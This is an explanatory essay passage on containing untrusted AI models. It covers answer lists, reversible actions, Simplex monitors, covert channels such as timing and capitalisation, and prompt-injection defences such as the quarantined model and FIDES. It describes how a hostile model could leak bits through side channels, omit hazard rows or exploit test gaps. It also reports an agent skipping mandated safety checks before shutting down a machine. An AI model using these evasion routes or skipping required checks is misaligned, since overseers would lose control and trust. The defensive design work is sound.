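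The other two counterexamples involved "clear of conflict". In the first, one aircraft was descending at 3,000 feet a minute, 1,000 feet above another and 150 feet away horizontally. The table gave no instruction, so the lower pilot was free to start climbing, and an order to descend one second later could come too late. In the second, two aircraft were closing at 2,350 feet a second with about seven seconds left, and the same one-second wait left the pilot too little time to respond.

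These four cases would come out differently in the council's table. Compared with flying without a warning system, the two "do not climb" advisories made things worse. The two "clear of conflict" answers left the pilot where they would have been anyway, so they would pass a test against that baseline, but only if pilots keep as good a lookout as they would without the system. Step five is for assumptions of this sort.

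Many counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X would have corrected its advice in time. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a looser test, under which an advisory passes if a later one can still correct it (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016). The new comparison took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot might manoeuvre. In a further 11 to 14 billion situations, no available advisory passed.

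In one of the remaining cases, an aircraft was descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and a second aircraft, 300 feet above it, was descending faster. The table gave "maintain descent", when an initial order to climb would have worked. The fastest descent ACAS X can order, 2,500 feet a minute, was too slow to get clear of the other aircraft, so by the time a second advisory took effect it was too late to correct the mistake.

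Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification of the table. They checked only the table's entries, but in flight ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring entries. They also assumed that the system has the exact positions of both aircraft, and they left out its separate adjustments for nearby ground and for other aircraft with the same equipment. Their conditions are sometimes stricter than necessary, so some counterexamples are false alarms.

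An untrusted model would need a stricter check. The researchers checked only the advisory that the table gives in each situation, but a hostile model could give any of the 17 advisories in any situation. The full list of advisories would fail that check, since "descend" is dangerous when the other aircraft is just below. The safety conditions would still be useful, because they don't depend on how the advisory was chosen. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar method to check a neural network considered as a replacement for the bulky table.

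### Consequences that reviewers miss

Few questions about roofs or invoices can be checked with equations of motion, so most lists include only the situations the reviewers think of. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries, they moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them as designed and nobody could drive them ashore.

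Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly identify different hazards. This is a reason to have two people fill in the table separately. If one finds 12 harmful situations, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, they have found 16 between them. The second person found half of the first person's 12, which suggests that the second person's 10 are about half of all the harmful situations. The total would then be about 20 (12 × 10 / 6), with about four still missing. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that all situations are equally easy to spot, and both people tend to miss obscure ones.

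Asking an AI model for more situations takes little effort and is often useful. Carlucci and colleagues did this, but warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out STPA. The hazards it found include a doctored system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. If the untrusted model helps to fill in the table, it can leave out the row describing a situation it would exploit. Its suggestions can add rows, but they should never be a reason to stop looking for more or to delete one.

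*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed an analysis of this kind is, the more likely people are to treat passing it as proof that the system is safe. Assumptions also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards weaken over months through changes that are each sensible, such as one more exception to a rule or more work for the same reviewers. The clerk's table was true of two builders in one autumn, so the council should check each row again before reusing it for the swimming pool.

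### How other people react

Answers can also do harm through the reactions of people the table leaves out. Builders who know that the council always takes the cheapest bid have a reason to keep their prices down. If they hear that a model may now choose a more expensive one, each might add £20,000 to its next bid. The model could then answer "A" every time and the council would still pay £20,000 more than before, which breaks its limit. "A" passed in every situation only because the table assumed the bids would not change.

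Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that even perfect advice can do this kind of harm. In one of their games, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. An attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. The defender loses 10 for a wrong guess. A correct guess earns the defender 2 against L and 4 against R, and declining earns 1 against L and 3 against R.

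Without advice, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3. If an honest AI privately tells the defender the true state, the defender guesses correctly, since that pays better whatever the attacker does. The attacker never sees the advice but knows that the AI exists, so the attacker expects a correct guess and plays L, which is the better move against it. The defender then gets 2, which is less than with no AI, even though the advice was true, private and helpful once given.

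Silence can do more damage. In a second game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI on the defender's side can publicly prove which. The attacker then chooses a major attack, a minor one or none. Each cell in the table lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

| The attacker's choice | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
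| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker cannot tell which kind of defender it faces. It launches a minor attack, which has its best average payoff, 1.5, and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender's strength becomes public and the attacker stays away. But the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

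Mattsson and colleagues built these games to show that such losses are possible, and give no indication of how common they are. The players are also perfectly rational and know each other's payoffs, which is more than anyone can say of roofers. Still, the games expose a gap in the condition that every answer has to meet. That condition compares the action and the baseline in the same situation s. If other people learn of the answer, or of the fact that somebody asked, they may turn s into a different situation s′, and the comparison becomes

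V(action(a), s′) ≥ V(b, s) − d.

The reviewer therefore needs to record, for each answer, who could find out about it and what they might do. The reviewer needs to do the same for the decision to consult a model, because people could learn of it even if every answer stays secret. Secrecy is an assumption, and a weak one if, for example, the town clerk could tell a brother who is a roofer.

In both games, the defender would avoid the loss if the AI could commit in advance to giving no information. A council can make a similar commitment about what it publishes. Suppose it asks a model each month which of its bridges most needs an inspection, and announces the answer only when that bridge turns out to be sound. Residents will soon start to worry in the months when they hear nothing. If the council commits in advance to publishing either every result on a fixed date or none of them, residents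 can't infer anything from its silence in a particular month.

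## Changing the actions until every answer is acceptable

When an answer fails the check, people can often keep it as an option by changing what they would do in response. The town clerk could keep "B" by having a solicitor confirm on the morning of signing that builder B is solvent, and by paying for work as B finishes it, so that no £38,000 deposit is at risk. "Neither" is harder to keep because nobody can rule out winter storms, so the clerk drops it and gives up the chance of a better bid in the spring.

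The actions in this invented example need more kinds of changes. A company sells theatre tickets online. When its website fails, an alarm calls an engineer, who fixes the fault 20 minutes into the outage. The company adds an untrusted model that reads the error messages and picks one of five answers. Ordinary software carries out the action for that answer. If the site is still down two minutes later, the software asks the model again. The alarm calls the engineer whatever the model answers, so the baseline is an outage of 20 minutes. The company will accept ten more minutes of outage and £500 of extra spending, but no damage to its customers' bookings.

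| Answer | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "restart" | Each restart sets the engineer back two minutes, and the model can ask for one again and again | Fails |
| "previous release" | If the database has changed since that release, the older software corrupts bookings | Fails |
| "second site" | A standby site can carry all the traffic at no extra charge | Passes |
| "add capacity" | The bill has no upper limit | Fails |
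| "do nothing" | The engineer fixes the fault at minute 20 | Passes |

### What each repair costs

The company could drop the three failing answers. This takes no work, but the engineer then has to handle every outage that one of them would have fixed. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test in which AI agents keep demonstration websites running as faults occur, includes two runs in which a release pointed to the wrong software package. The correct fix was to go back a release, which a list without "previous release" would have ruled out. In one run the agent went back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within another five.

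A precondition allows an answer only in situations where it is safe. Before going back to the previous release, the company's software checks whether the database has the structure that release expects, and does nothing if it doesn't. The company therefore can't go back when a bad release arrives with a database change, which may be often, since one update can include both. Copying the data before every update could make going back possible in some of those cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that going back may require such a copy or a reversible database change. But restoring the copy would erase every booking made since the update, so the software would also have to save those bookings and enter them again.

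The software has to take its reading directly from the database and treat a missing reading as a failed test. It has to check the second site's capacity the same way, since that site passed only because it had room for all the traffic. The network-repair system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) confirms that there is enough spare equipment before it takes a device out of service. It also blocks any action that would affect too much of the network and refers that action to a person.

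A cap limits how much harm an action can do. The ticket company's software tracks its total spending on capacity during the outage and stops at £500. If the cap applied to each answer separately, three answers could spend £1,500. The drawback is that £500 may buy too little capacity on the morning a popular show goes on sale. The company also caps the number of actions at three. Each action on the list delays the engineer by at most two minutes, so the longest possible outage becomes 26 minutes.

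Delaying an action gives somebody time to object. This suits a payment that can wait until Monday, as long as somebody checks the payments before then. It works less well in an outage, where a ten-minute pause would cut the time saved by a right answer from 18 minutes to eight.

The company could also carry out an action in stages. For example, its software could send 5% of visitors to the second site, check that they can buy tickets, and then send the rest. This takes longer, and it catches only harm that appears quickly.

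### Actions that people can undo

Making an action reversible is often the most useful repair, because it lets a model try something and fail. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an AI agent that repairs cloud services under this rule. The software around the agent refuses any command that has no way back, or replaces it with one that has, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. The agent works in plans of at most 20 commands. The software records the state of the service before each plan and then measures how bad things are:

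μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × machines out of action,

where the w's are weights. If μ is no higher after the plan than before it, the changes stand. Otherwise the software undoes them. Each finished plan therefore leaves the service no worse than it was, and the same holds after any number of plans.

Using GPT-4o, an older model, the agent repaired nine of 13 test problems. When limited to one plan per problem, it repaired two. When it could try again but not undo its failed attempts, it repaired three, because each failure left more for the next plan to fix.

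The guarantee covers only the moments between plans. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a bad repair raises μ from 15 to 30 before the software restores it to 15, and the service's users would be affected while μ was 30. The guarantee also assumes that undoing a plan restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues accept that this is difficult when a service deals with the outside world. If the ticket site emails 4,000 customers to say that their show is cancelled, the software can't undo the effect on customers who have read the message. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems for voiding agents' actions, such as mistaken payments, but these would need the recipient's cooperation.

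People, rather than the model, should write both the action and the procedure for undoing it. The security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) may take only reversible actions unattended, such as isolating an email, and its software first tries each one on a copy of the network. That trial is sensible because even a reversible action can do damage, such as cutting off the only server that lets computers find one another. But the agent also has to write the script that reverses each action. If the model were untrusted, that script would be free text from the model, and people would run it when something had already gone wrong.

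Scores for reversibility need similar care. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives each type of action a score r, from 0.90 for undoing a configuration change down to 0.10 for a restart, and calculates

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r).

Here B is the estimated disruption from the action, and B_max is the largest estimate among the actions under consideration. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the others go to a person. Undoing a configuration change always scores at least 0.90, so it always runs automatically. Reverting to the previous release looks like the same sort of action, but at the ticket company it can corrupt bookings, so a score for the type of action can't replace the precondition. A restart scores 0.10 if it is the only candidate but 0.64 if another candidate's estimated disruption is two and a half times as large, whereas the company's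 £500 cap stays the same regardless of the other options.

### Taking over in time

When a precondition fails or the model runs out of attempts, the company takes its default action, which is to leave the site to the engineer. This requires nothing extra, because the engineer is already at work. But a default action helps only if it still works after the company has acted on the model's last answer. For example, if a restart erases the error messages, the engineer may not be able to finish by minute 26, so the software should save the messages before every action.

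Control engineers have a standard design for this problem, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues devised in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. An untrusted controller runs the machine well but with no guarantee of safety, a simple controller can keep the machine out of danger, and a monitor switches control between them. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running.

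The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. In state x, the monitor lets the untrusted controller's command u through only if

f(x, u, w) is in R for every disturbance w in W,

where f gives the state at the next check and W contains the disturbances that the engineers have allowed for. Suppose the machine starts in R. If the command passes, the machine will still be in R at the next check. If it fails, the simple controller takes over from a state in R, which is all it needs. (The limits must also hold between checks.) As with a list of acceptable answers, the argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted part made its choice.

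For example, suppose a server room must not get hotter than 30°C. Without cooling it warms by half a degree a minute. The monitor reads the thermometer every five minutes, and the simple controller needs three minutes to take effect. An untrusted controller might switch the cooling off just after a reading, so the monitor has to take over at

30 − 0.5 × (5 + 3) = 26°C.

If it reads the thermometer every minute, it can wait until 28°C. Faster checks therefore leave the untrusted controller more room to save energy.

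This calculation is much harder for real systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge in a Simplex design. Its rule for self-driving cars computes all the positions the car could reach and switches to the safe controller if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a possible position of another car. A monitor that allows for every possibility will switch often, and the safe controller may perform worse, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out. In the traditional design, the safe controller then keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the untrusted controller, which they retrained while the system was running. They tried this on a ground rover and a simulated artificial pancreas, among other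 systems.

A provably safe controller can also be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need for one. Its fallback controller, which may contain errors, proposes a sequence of commands for getting back to safety. The monitor checks that sequence before it lets the untrusted controller take another step, and it keeps the last sequence that passed in case the next one fails. The ticket company could do something similar by testing the engineer's repair procedure against each state the model might leave the site in.

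More recent work applies the design to machines that contain neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before use can't guarantee that such a machine will meet only the situations its designers expected, and that complete verification of realistic systems is not yet feasible. It therefore adds a Simplex monitor to the machine, which takes its thresholds from the tests and its safety rules from whatever the engineers managed to verify.

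### Limits on cooling plant

Google has applied such limits to an AI that controls data centre cooling. In 2016, its AI system recommended cooling settings, but operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which chose new settings every five minutes and applied them itself. The AI could choose only settings that met the operators' safety limits, and the control system at each site then checked them against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control passed to a neutral state, and the operators could go back to the old rules at any time.

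Gamble and Gao reported energy savings of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. They had restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings as a result. The figures come from the company's own announcement. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier Google figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy, drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

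*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in far more detail, at a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the plant's existing rules ran the cooling on alternate days. After allowing for weather and demand, the researchers found that the AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. They had already tuned the existing rules for the trial, so they think the savings would be larger at an ordinary plant.

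The AI chose 12 settings, such as the chilled-water temperature (40 to 52°F) and the number of cooling towers (one to three). It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 limits on results such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations that met the limits on settings, discarded those it predicted would break a limit on results, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

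Software can enforce a limit on a setting with certainty by comparing two numbers. A limit on a result depends on a forecast, which here came from the AI's own neural networks. Luo and colleagues say that the AI met the limits on results most of the time, about as often as the plant's existing rules did. If the AI had been hostile, its forecasts would have been useless, and the plant would have relied on its fallback, which returned control to the existing rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted combination. People could also switch the AI off.

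Writing the limits down was difficult. The plant managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that were routine under the existing rules. The researchers and the equipment supplier relaxed limits as they found these problems. With an untrusted model, each relaxation would change the worst case, so somebody would have to repeat the check.

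A limit also depends on the accuracy of the sensor used to enforce it. In one case, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading in the pipe to exactly 45°F. If the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the same setting would have pushed the real temperature over the limit.

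*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial at a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let the AI control four of a room's cooling units, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The table shows the fall in cooling energy used per unit of server energy.

| Units under AI control | When in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
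|---|---|---|---|
| Four | May | 15–18% | 14% |
| Six | September | 16% | 16% |
| All | October and November | 21% | 20% |

The AI broke no safety limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation. The operator's caution reduced savings for about half a year, but it ensured that a bad policy in May could have directly affected only four units. An even more careful first stage is to let the AI choose settings without applying them. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes a plan to do this for supercomputers, using software that logs the AI's choices and compares them with the existing controller's.

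Zhan and colleagues also compared several AI methods in a small test room with 22 servers. Two of them used little energy but let the room get too hot. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a system that first learned to imitate safe behaviour. Software then corrected the system's actions before they took effect. This system broke temperature limits far less often than systems that were only penalized during training for breaking them.

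None of these controllers was adversarial, so the trials are better evidence of how much the limits reduce performance than of how well they would contain a harmful controller. There have also been few trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says AI control of large working data centres is at an early stage.

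### Testing all 125 sequences

The ticket company has only five answers and three turns, so it can test everything the model could do. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sequences. The company builds a copy of its website, creates a fault, and runs each sequence, with a script that makes the engineer's repair at the end. At half an hour a run, this takes about 63 hours on one copy, or a little over six hours on ten. The company then repeats the test for other kinds of fault. (With ten turns there would be nearly ten million sequences.)

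Suppose 13 of the 125 sequences damage bookings, namely those in which the model answers "previous release" at least twice. The second such answer leaves the site two releases back, but the precondition compared the database with only the more recent of those two releases. Each answer had passed on its own. The company now allows "previous release" once per outage, treats any repeat as "do nothing", and runs the test again.

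Tests on the copy may still be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that their agent solved eight problems in one set of tests by restarting the parts that had failed. This worked because the artificial faults disappeared after a restart, but a wrong setting or a broken disk would remain. A company that tested on such a copy would overestimate how well restarting works. A copy may also have too few visitors to overload the second site, or too little data to show how long a release takes to load. It isn't connected to a real bank or ticket agency, and its scripted engineer doesn't make the mistakes a tired person would. A hostile model could wait to use its most harmful sequence of actions until one of these differences mattered.

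If the tests are right, the company can work out how good the model has to be. A right first answer ends the outage at minute 2 and saves 18 minutes. Wrong answers cost at most six. If the first answer is right in a share p of outages, the gains and losses balance when

18p = 6(1 − p),

which gives p = 25%. Asking pays on average if the model is right more often than that. If exactly one of the five answers is right each time, a random pick succeeds in 20% of outages and could lengthen the average outage by 1.2 minutes. A model that is right half the time shortens it by at least six.

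The threshold is slightly too high, because a right second answer would still save 16 minutes. With a limit of one action, wrong answers would waste at most two minutes and the threshold would fall to 10%, but the model would have no second chance. In the other *SRE-Marathon* run, the agent identified the right service but made three failed attempts before it rolled back a release, which was the right fix but came too late to help. A limit of three actions would have stopped the agent just before the rollback.

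The 25% matters only for deciding whether the model is worth asking. Even if the model is wrong every time, the outage ends by minute 26, which the company has already accepted.

### Microsoft's operations agent

Microsoft has moved toward a similar approach with its Azure SRE Agent, a real product that does the job in the ticket company example. It investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe what they learned from running it for a year. They now assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either through its own error or because somebody planted instructions in a log.

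One incident shows why ordinary software should enforce a precondition. Microsoft had told the agent to complete five safety checks before it shut down any virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed when the agent had completed only three. The agent recalled an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. It could skip the remaining checks because they were only instructions. The ticket company's model can't skip the database test, because it has no part in running it.

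Microsoft currently lets the agent read anything, requires a person's approval for every change, and forbids deletion. Under this rule, four of the ticket company's five answers would have to wait for approval. If the engineer took five minutes to wake up and approve a request, a right first answer would save 13 minutes instead of 18. Mehta and Agarwal recognise this drawback, and say that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time".

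They are therefore building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions would go ahead and the rest would wait for a person. They call this the least settled part of their design. The guard has a harder task than the ticket company's check, because the agent writes its own commands and the guard has to assess each one during an incident. The ticket company judged its five actions months earlier, with time to test them. But Microsoft's agent can attempt repairs that nobody thought to list.

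Microsoft's customer guide *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* also describes a higher permission level at which the agent can restart services and add capacity directly. It recommends this level "After you trust the agent's behavior". With a spending cap and a limit on restarts, a customer could allow both actions from the first day without trusting the agent, as long as the permission allowed nothing else.

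## Making sure nothing but the answer gets through

The town clerk's guarantee holds only if nothing but "A", "B" or "neither" gets out of the model. If the model can add a note, the clerk may act on it, and nobody has checked what that could lead to.

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from reaching the program's owner. Besides obvious routes such as files and messages, the program could encode data in its bill, since the owner has to get a copy, or in how hard it makes the computer work, which another program on the same machine can measure.

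Lampson's rules for confining a program carry over to AI models. The program must remember nothing from one use to the next. The customer must decide what goes into every remaining channel, including the bill, and trusted software must enforce that decision, even if that means slowing the program down. A customer who finds this too burdensome can limit how much a channel carries instead of closing it. Timing is the hardest channel to close. Lipner wrote in 1975 that closing it "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in course slides from Portland State University (2007). Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a designer should expect to miss some.

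### Enforcing the list

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one in those proportions. With *constrained decoding*, the software first strikes out every token that could not lead to a permitted answer. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and T is the set of tokens left, the software picks t with probability

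p(t) / Σ p(u), with u ranging over T.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 4% to "A", 5% to "B", 1% to "neither" and 90% to words that would begin an explanation. After the software removes the explanations, the probabilities of the three remaining answers become 40%, 50% and 10%.

AI companies offer constrained decoding to their customers, but it has gaps. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three: a refusal takes precedence over the required format, an answer can be cut off at its length limit, and words from a fixed list can come back with different capitalization. The constraint also covers only the model's final output, not its reasoning or tool use. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says there is "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but the same page lists refusals and length limits as cases in which the output may not fit the format.

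The council therefore still needs its own short program to check the output, with no AI in it. The program does four things.

1. It takes the model's final output and ignores any reasoning.
2. It compares the whole output with the list, ignoring capitals. A sentence that merely contains the letter "B" fails.
3. If the output matches an answer, the program shows the clerk the council's own copy of that answer. Otherwise it shows the default, "A".
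4. It keeps everything else away from the clerk.

The third step matters because the model can vary the capitalisation of its answer. There are 128 ways to capitalise the seven letters of "neither" and two ways to write each of the other answers. A program that forwarded the model's text would therefore let through 132 different outputs, or about 7 bits instead of the 1.58 the council had counted on.

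The safety argument depends on this program, which is short enough to read in a few minutes. Constrained decoding only makes the model less likely to waste its turn on a badly formatted answer. A second AI model would be a poor substitute for the program, because it could misjudge the output or follow instructions hidden in it.

The program can only check what passes through it. In the security tests where Claude models got into other organisations' systems, a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The council's model needs only the bids and the question, so it should have no tools, no network connection and no other files.

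### Keeping explanations away from the clerk

A clerk who is about to spend £190,000 will want to know why the model prefers builder B. But an explanation is free text, and reading it may change what the clerk does. What happens next then depends on both the answer a and the explanation x. It is action(a, x) instead of action(a), so a reviewer would have to check every x the model could write.

The council could offer a list of reasons instead, such as "materials", "timetable" and "guarantee". Three answers with three reasons make nine combinations, or 3.2 bits, and a reviewer can check all nine. A page number is less safe than it looks, because it would send the clerk to text that a builder wrote, apparently on the model's recommendation.

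The model can still reason at length before it answers, which may improve the answer, as long as the program passes on only the answer. If engineers need the reasoning to find a fault, someone with no part in the decision can read it after the clerk has signed.

### Time, failures and retries

Suppose the clerk who asks the question can see when the answer arrives, how many attempts it took, why an attempt failed and how much output the AI company charged for. The model can vary each of these, so each could carry information besides the answer.

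| What the clerk can see | Possibilities | Bits | What the council does instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second at which the answer arrives, up to noon | 10,800 | 13.4 | Releases every result at noon |
| Which of ten attempts succeeded | 10 | 3.3 | Sets a maximum and hides the count |
| Whether a failure was a refusal, a broken-off answer or a wrong format | 3 | 1.6 | Treats every failure as the default |
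| The length of the output, up to 20,000 tokens | 20,000 | 14.3 | Caps the length and sends the bill to another office |

The arrival time and the bill could each carry more than eight times as much information as the answer. Once the council makes these changes, the clerk sees only one of three words, delivered at noon. Nobody can tell from an "A" whether the model chose it, refused to answer or never replied.

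The clerk loses nothing by waiting until noon, but the ticket company loses sales every second its website is down. If its model usually answers within a minute, the company could release each answer at the next ten-second mark. That delays each answer by at most ten seconds and leaves six possible release times, which can carry 2.6 bits. This is Lampson's less demanding option of limiting a channel without closing it.

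Retries need a limit even when nobody can see how many there were. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a weakness of this kind in CaMeL, an earlier defence for AI agents. CaMeL tracks secret data while a program runs, but a loop outside the tracking restarts the program when a run fails. Whether one run fails can reveal a single bit of a secret, which most such systems tolerate, but unlimited reruns can reveal the whole secret. The total that many permitted answers can reveal or do must be calculated separately.

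When an answer is a list, its length and order must also be restricted. If the council asks which of 20 files are invoices, the model makes 20 yes-or-no choices, which carry 20 bits. If it may name the files in any order, the order can carry information too, for a total of about 62 bits. If it may also repeat names, there is no limit. Anthropic's service can't enforce a maximum length for a list or a maximum value for a number, so the council's program has to reject lists that are too long, remove repeats and sort the remaining names.

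A side route does harm only if someone reacts to what comes through it. Lampson had in mind an owner watching for the signal, and anyone whose model reads secrets should also assume that someone is watching. The roofing clerk isn't decoding arrival times, but might still take a slow answer as a sign that the bids were close and ask for a second opinion that the council hadn't planned for.

### Designs that limit what a document can do

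Software engineers have developed similar restrictions to defend AI agents against prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs, three of which use something like an answer list.

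In the *action selector*, the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions. A shop's chatbot might be able to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password or payment settings. The model chooses one of these actions based on the customer's request and never sees the result, so text in the shop's records can't influence it. The customer's own message can still influence it, but only by making it choose a different action from the list. In one version, software compares each request with a list of approved requests, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that "presumably all the requests in the allowlist are safe to execute". Somebody has to check that they are, as the clerk did for the three answers. The design also moves most of the work from the model to the people who write the actions.

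*Map-reduce* is for large numbers of documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything and sends the email, instructions in a single malicious file could lead it to collect other files and send them to an outsider. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and returns only true if the file is an invoice or false if it isn't. The agent then gathers the files marked true, and another model writes and sends the email.

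A malicious file can now do no more than get itself marked as an invoice. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting an actual invoice. But the file still reaches the accounts department, and the attacker will be paid if the staff there pay whatever arrives. If they first match each invoice to an order, the attacker only wastes a few minutes of their time. In the last step, the model that writes the email must not read the files or even their names, since an attacker may have chosen those too. Ordinary software can attach the files by number.

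Separating the files protects against a malicious file but not against a malicious model. With 200 files, one malicious file can change only one of the 200 values. But the same model reads every file, so a model with aims of its own could change all 200, hiding every real invoice and passing every false one. Designers who use an untrusted model this way therefore need to analyze the worst case for the whole set of answers.

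The last step can also be a calculation that uses no model, as long as one false value can't move the result far. Suppose a council wants the usual price of slate, and five documents give prices of £48, £50, £51, £53 and £9,000 a square metre. A check that each output is a number would accept all five. The £9,000 figure raises the average to £1,840, but the median is £51.

The third design follows a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison and uses two models. A planning model takes instructions from the user and can use tools. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted material and has no tools. When the quarantined model produces text, such as an email address it found in a document, ordinary software stores the text under a name like "address 1". The planning model can then use "address 1" as the recipient of a message without reading the stored text, and the software fills in the real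 address when it sends the message.

This protects the planning model from planted instructions, but not whoever receives the text. A malicious document can still supply the wrong address, and if the quarantined model drafts a reply to a colleague, the draft can contain false claims or instructions aimed at that colleague. In a design with an answer list, such stored text counts as free text and should not appear in anything a person will read and act on.

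### Labels for untrusted information

Larger systems need to track where their data came from. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything a model writes after reading untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before the agent does anything consequential, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the choice.

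Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from doing much of what people want. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it. FIDES handles this in five steps.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software stores them where the planning model can't read them.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no: is there a meeting request?
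3. The planning model reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants, which the software also stores.
5. The planning model creates the event from the stored details without reading them.

At step 3 the planning model reads something untrusted, so the strict rule would forbid step 5. FIDES allows an exception by adding the data's type to its label. The types range from yes-or-no values, which can carry the least information, through choices from a fixed list, to free text, which can carry the most. A yes-or-no value gives the emails at most one bit of influence over the plan, and Costa and colleagues consider one bit unlikely to deliver an injection. That seems right, since a yes-or-no value can't contain an instruction. But a malicious email can still cause a false "yes" and put a meeting in the calendar that nobody asked for.

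Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary agent followed the attacker's instructions 152 times. The researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES with its label checks, after inspecting and excluding three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded. They left constrained decoding out of the version they tested, so the result provides no evidence about the exception for yes-or-no values. Some of the attacks they excluded across the various agents had changed the wording of a text but not the agent's actions. Excluding these is reasonable when counting hijacked agents, but a person reading the text might still consider the attack successful. FIDES also leaves timing out of its formal model.

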